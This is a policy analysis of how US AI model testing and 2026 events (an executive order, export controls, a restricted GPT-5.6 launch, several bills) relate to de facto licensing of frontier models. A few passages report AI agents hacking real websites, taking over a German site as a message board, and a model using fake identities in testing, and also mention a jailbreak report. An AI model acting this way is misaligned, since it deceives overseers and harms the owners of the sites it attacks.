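In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had hacking abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the policy debate changed strikingly after that announcement. The change was clearest among Trump administration officials, who had dismissed such risks for months and mostly worked on overriding state AI laws.

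The White House then prepared an executive order on testing. According to a commentary in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a leaked draft provided for a 90-day review, and the president declined to sign it because it was too regulatory. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which was almost the same but shortened the review to 30 days.

The order told a small group of national security officials to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models cross the threshold. The government gets these models first, then "trusted partners", including companies that run critical infrastructure, and then the public. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the order has no public criteria for choosing the partners.

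On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July.

While they were unavailable, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 and had shown the government the model and its launch plans. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general release.

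The administration completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In early December, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. No federal statute requires such audits, so it may be unclear whether the government can enforce the deadline until a developer misses it.

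| Date | Step | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Layering: a classified benchmark and a new framework on top of existing voluntary agreements |
| 12 June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Conversion: officials used trade law to take an AI product off the market |
| 26 June | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Conversion: a voluntary preview became a way to ask for permission |
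| August | Unpublished framework | Layering, as far as outsiders can tell |
| December | Deadline for hiring auditors | Layering: private audits on top of government tests |

Both steps that held back a model were conversions, in which officials found the power to block a release in a law written for other purposes. The order itself gave nobody that power. The staff of the employment commission carried out the conversion there, but there is no public sign that the testers at CAISI did so in these cases.

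### Is it licensing?

Conner argued that the arrangement amounts to licensing in an article for the Center for American Progress, and again in October on the legal website Lawfare. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But in his view the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which are the main things a licensing authority decides. The action against Anthropic also showed other developers what could happen if they refused a request, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to one.

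A think tank on the political right has made the same complaint as the president's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the voluntary programme as an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly found that the administration was shaping the industry case by case, without clear rules, while saying that AI should not be regulated.

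The label fits GPT-5.6 better than it fits the Anthropic models. OpenAI waited 12 days for the government's consent, though no statute required a licence. Anthropic had already released Fable, so the export controls worked more like a product recall. Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system. Developers have launched many models since, and outsiders do not know whether each launch waited for approval. In September a senior official said the government examined every new frontier model before foreign partners received it. This suggests a regular check, but officials can test a model without claiming the right to block its release.

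The legal basis is weak as well. Just Security, a website on national security law, noted that the order cites no statute that would allow a permit system and predicted that courts would quickly stop one without that backing. Export controls gave the Commerce Department a statute to rely on, but *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, argued that the department was using this law for something it was not designed to do. The models were back within three weeks, which left little time for a court to rule.

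The improvised power gave people who distrust the administration a reason to want a proper law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly that one president can do this in secret. Support for a licensing law can therefore come from fear of unchecked power as well as from test results.

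### Earlier bills had weaker powers

Before any of this, in 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to submit them for government testing before selling them. The proposal was fairly close to an access-only mandate. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the senators placed the testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than in the Commerce Department centre that was already testing models.

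The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would have relied much more on the centre. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would have established the centre in law and let it license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. A developer that failed to report a hazard the auditors had found could have been fined $1 million per violation. Developers would still not have needed a licence for their models.

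The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock considered the draft the best federal plan so far for the most advanced models, but thought this provision would make it do more harm than good as written.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that this is unusually fast for Congress. The draft had given most of the new duties to the centre's director, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* found that the July bill never mentions the centre and gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce.

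A Senate draft in September included a power to block releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a requirement that developers design their products to prevent catastrophes. The draft would also have let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

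### The three bills of December

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators based inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who may block | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | The government, because every release needs approval | The government, for dangerous models |
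| Role of the existing centre | It would set binding requirements for developers | A new regulator at Commerce would run the system | A new regulator at Commerce would run the system |

The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. Only the MONITOR Act is strictly a licensing bill, and they say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The other two would let the government stop particular models without making every developer wait for permission. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and contains no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

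The office of Representative Jacobs had announced an outline for the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It is still a discussion draft, but the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Its evaluators would test a model before release and also before the company used it internally, a stage that tests tied to the release date miss. The centre could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

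These powers go well beyond measuring how capable a model is, as testers do now. To limit the rate of improvement, CAISI would have to decide how much progress is too much. The draft would give it this decision, one of the hardest in AI policy, before it has any experience with smaller ones.

Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI once estimated, it would grow nearly fivefold in that time. The emergency power would also exist for most of that period without the standards meant to guide its use, much as in June 2026.

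The FRONTIER Act may have a different problem with coverage. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below that threshold. If the revised bill keeps the threshold, the government could gain the power to block dangerous models, but the law might not cover many of them.

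### Looking for traces of the testers

Process tracing is a way to study causes in a single case. Researchers divide a causal claim into steps and look for the evidence each step should have left behind. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1997) distinguished between evidence a claim needs in order to survive and evidence that would nearly prove it. For example, a robbery suspect can't be guilty if he was in another city at the time, but being in the right city is only weak evidence of guilt. Being caught with the stolen money is strong evidence.

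There is little sign that legislators relied on the centre's findings, which we would expect them to have done if testing led to the power to block. The campaign groups' September letter to Senate leaders relied on incidents and whistleblowers instead. In the same week, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill, and its headline roughly describes the mood.

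One test result from Britain's AISI did become part of the public argument. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, listed AISI's finding that an Anthropic model had used several fake identities, alongside cases in which OpenAI's agents had hacked real websites. This suggests that government test results can attract attention when they are public. The American centre had stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, so legislators had few recent findings to cite. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence that testing did not influence them than it would be if the centre published freely. Some legislators may also have heard results in classified briefings.

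The centre's staff could also have shaped events by helping to draft or run the June measures. The order put security officials in charge, which left the staff little to run. The export controls came from the centre's own department, so its testers may have been asked for advice. But Transformer reported that the decision to impose them had apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, and was not based on any formal testing process or agreed threshold. If that is right, a private company's warning led to the controls, rather than the government's three years of testing.

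Testing may have made the government's request about GPT-5.6 easier for OpenAI to accept, without having prompted the request. OpenAI had been giving the centre early access since 2024, so showing officials an unreleased model was routine by June 2026. A company without that habit might have resisted, or launched before anyone in government had seen the model.

Earlier testing also resembles what the order asked for. Shortly before Trump signed it, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, pointed out that the centre already evaluated models before deployment. The institute cited a proposal that developers share models with the centre a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. The order set a similar timetable but put the NSA in charge. The institute had used the centre's work to argue against regulation, which fits the pessimistic prediction about testing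 bodies.

The bills give mixed evidence on whether legislators wanted to build on the centre. The June House draft and the SAFE AI Act would both expand it, while the 2025 bill and the July version of the FRONTIER Act bypassed it. The July FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would leave testing to private organisations. A press release carried by Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praising the July bill and calling for a competitive market of verifiers.

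A new regulator at Commerce might still recruit the centre's staff and use its methods, even if the statute gives it a different name. The SAFE AI Act would need government evaluators from the start, and its sponsors would have found this much harder to propose if no agency had ever tested a model. Klobuchar also assumed that government experts exist when she insisted in September that developers work with them. Testing probably did more to influence the design of some of these bills than to create the demand for them, which fits Pierson's view that learning from earlier policies matters most when officials draw up the options.

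A comparison with Britain also counts against testing as the main cause. AISI has far more money than CAISI, publishes more and has had steadier leadership, yet British ministers rejected compulsory tests in the same month that American legislators produced three bills with a power to block releases. If good testing led to blocking powers, Britain should have pursued them first. The comparison is imperfect because most leading developers are American and the US government has much more leverage over them.

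### Rival explanations

The influence of security agencies explains the executive steps better than the testing centre's influence does. The order has a classified threshold, a leading role for the NSA and a focus on hacking, as one would expect if those agencies were the main force behind it. The timing fits too, since the White House changed course after Anthropic announced what its own work had shown Mythos could do. However, concern about hacking does not explain why the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models, or let officials slow the growth of capabilities.

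Public incidents fit those parts of the bill much better. By early September people knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and had taken over a German website to use as a message board. A legislator who had read about agents acting on their own would naturally want rules on liability, human oversight and the use of models inside companies. But most of this news came after the June order and the export controls, so it cannot explain them.

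Incidents did not lead to legislation quickly either. Irwin found Congress largely occupied with other matters in early September, with the Senate away until the 14th. Two weeks after the Senate returned, its negotiations on AI safety had stalled. Similarly, in American coal mining, only some terrible explosions led to new laws.

The November elections help to explain the next step. Democrats won control of Congress from January 2027, and the outline of the SAFE AI Act appeared about two weeks after the vote. The change on state laws is especially relevant here, because the House draft in June and the Senate draft in September would both have overridden them, but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. However, the elections came too late to have caused anything the administration did in the summer, and the Senate draft already contained a power to block releases.

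These causes probably worked one after another. Mythos alarmed security officials, who obtained the order. The Commerce Department then showed that the government could take a model off the market. The summer's incidents widened the concern beyond hacking, and the election made a stronger bill worth writing. Testing could have contributed at each stage, but the events can be explained without it. The timing also favours these causes over testing, because they changed in 2026, when demands for a blocking power grew, whereas the centre's appropriation had stayed the same for three years.

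### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. A researcher might start by assigning a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the centre's testing was a main cause of the June export controls. The evidence is that public accounts of the decision mention Amazon's report and no government test.

Suppose this evidence would have a probability of 0.3 if the claim were true, because officials might keep a classified test secret, and 0.6 if it were false. The probability that the claim is true is then

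(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.33

These numbers are invented for illustration. The result depends on the starting probability and the ratio between 0.3 and 0.6, so 0.03 and 0.06 would give the same answer from the same starting point. Someone who started at 0.8 would end at 0.67 and still believe the claim, while someone who started at 0.2 would end at 0.11.

Another piece of evidence of the same strength would lower the researcher's estimate from 0.33 to 0.2, but only if it were independent of the first. Much of the public evidence is not independent, because if the centre publishes nothing about a model, journalists, campaigners and legislators will all fail to mention its tests for the same reason. Counting each omission separately would make the case against testing as the cause look much stronger than it is.

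An internal document could change the estimate far more. Suppose the probability that the Commerce Department's file on the 12 June decision contains an assessment by the centre is 0.5 if testing was a main cause and 0.05 if it was not. Finding an assessment would raise the researcher's probability that testing was a main cause from 0.33 to about 0.83. A complete file without one would lower it to about 0.21. A missing assessment would change the estimate less because even an influential centre might have given its advice by telephone.

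That file is probably the most valuable document for this question. It would show what Amazon reported, whether anybody at the centre checked it, and what persuaded officials to let the models return on 1 July. The government's correspondence with OpenAI about GPT-5.6 would be the next most valuable source. It should show who asked for the limited launch and whether a test result preceded the approval on 8 July. If the centre's scientists had to clear the model, the case that testing was a cause of de facto licensing would be much stronger, whatever happened with Anthropic.

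The unpublished August framework would show who tests models now and what happens after a bad result. It would show less about causes, because officials completed it after both interventions. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Even if the group wins, it may not get the most useful papers, because American freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold classified material and many records of internal deliberation, and does not apply to Congress.

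The best evidence about the bills would be their sponsors' drafting files. Congressional staff often ask agencies for technical help with a bill, so early drafts of the SAFE AI Act might contain comments from the centre's testers. A paragraph from them on test methods would show that they had influenced the bill's details. A memo from before June 2026 asking for the power to stop a release would be much stronger evidence, and would make the testers look more like MacDonagh's inspectors than their public statements do.
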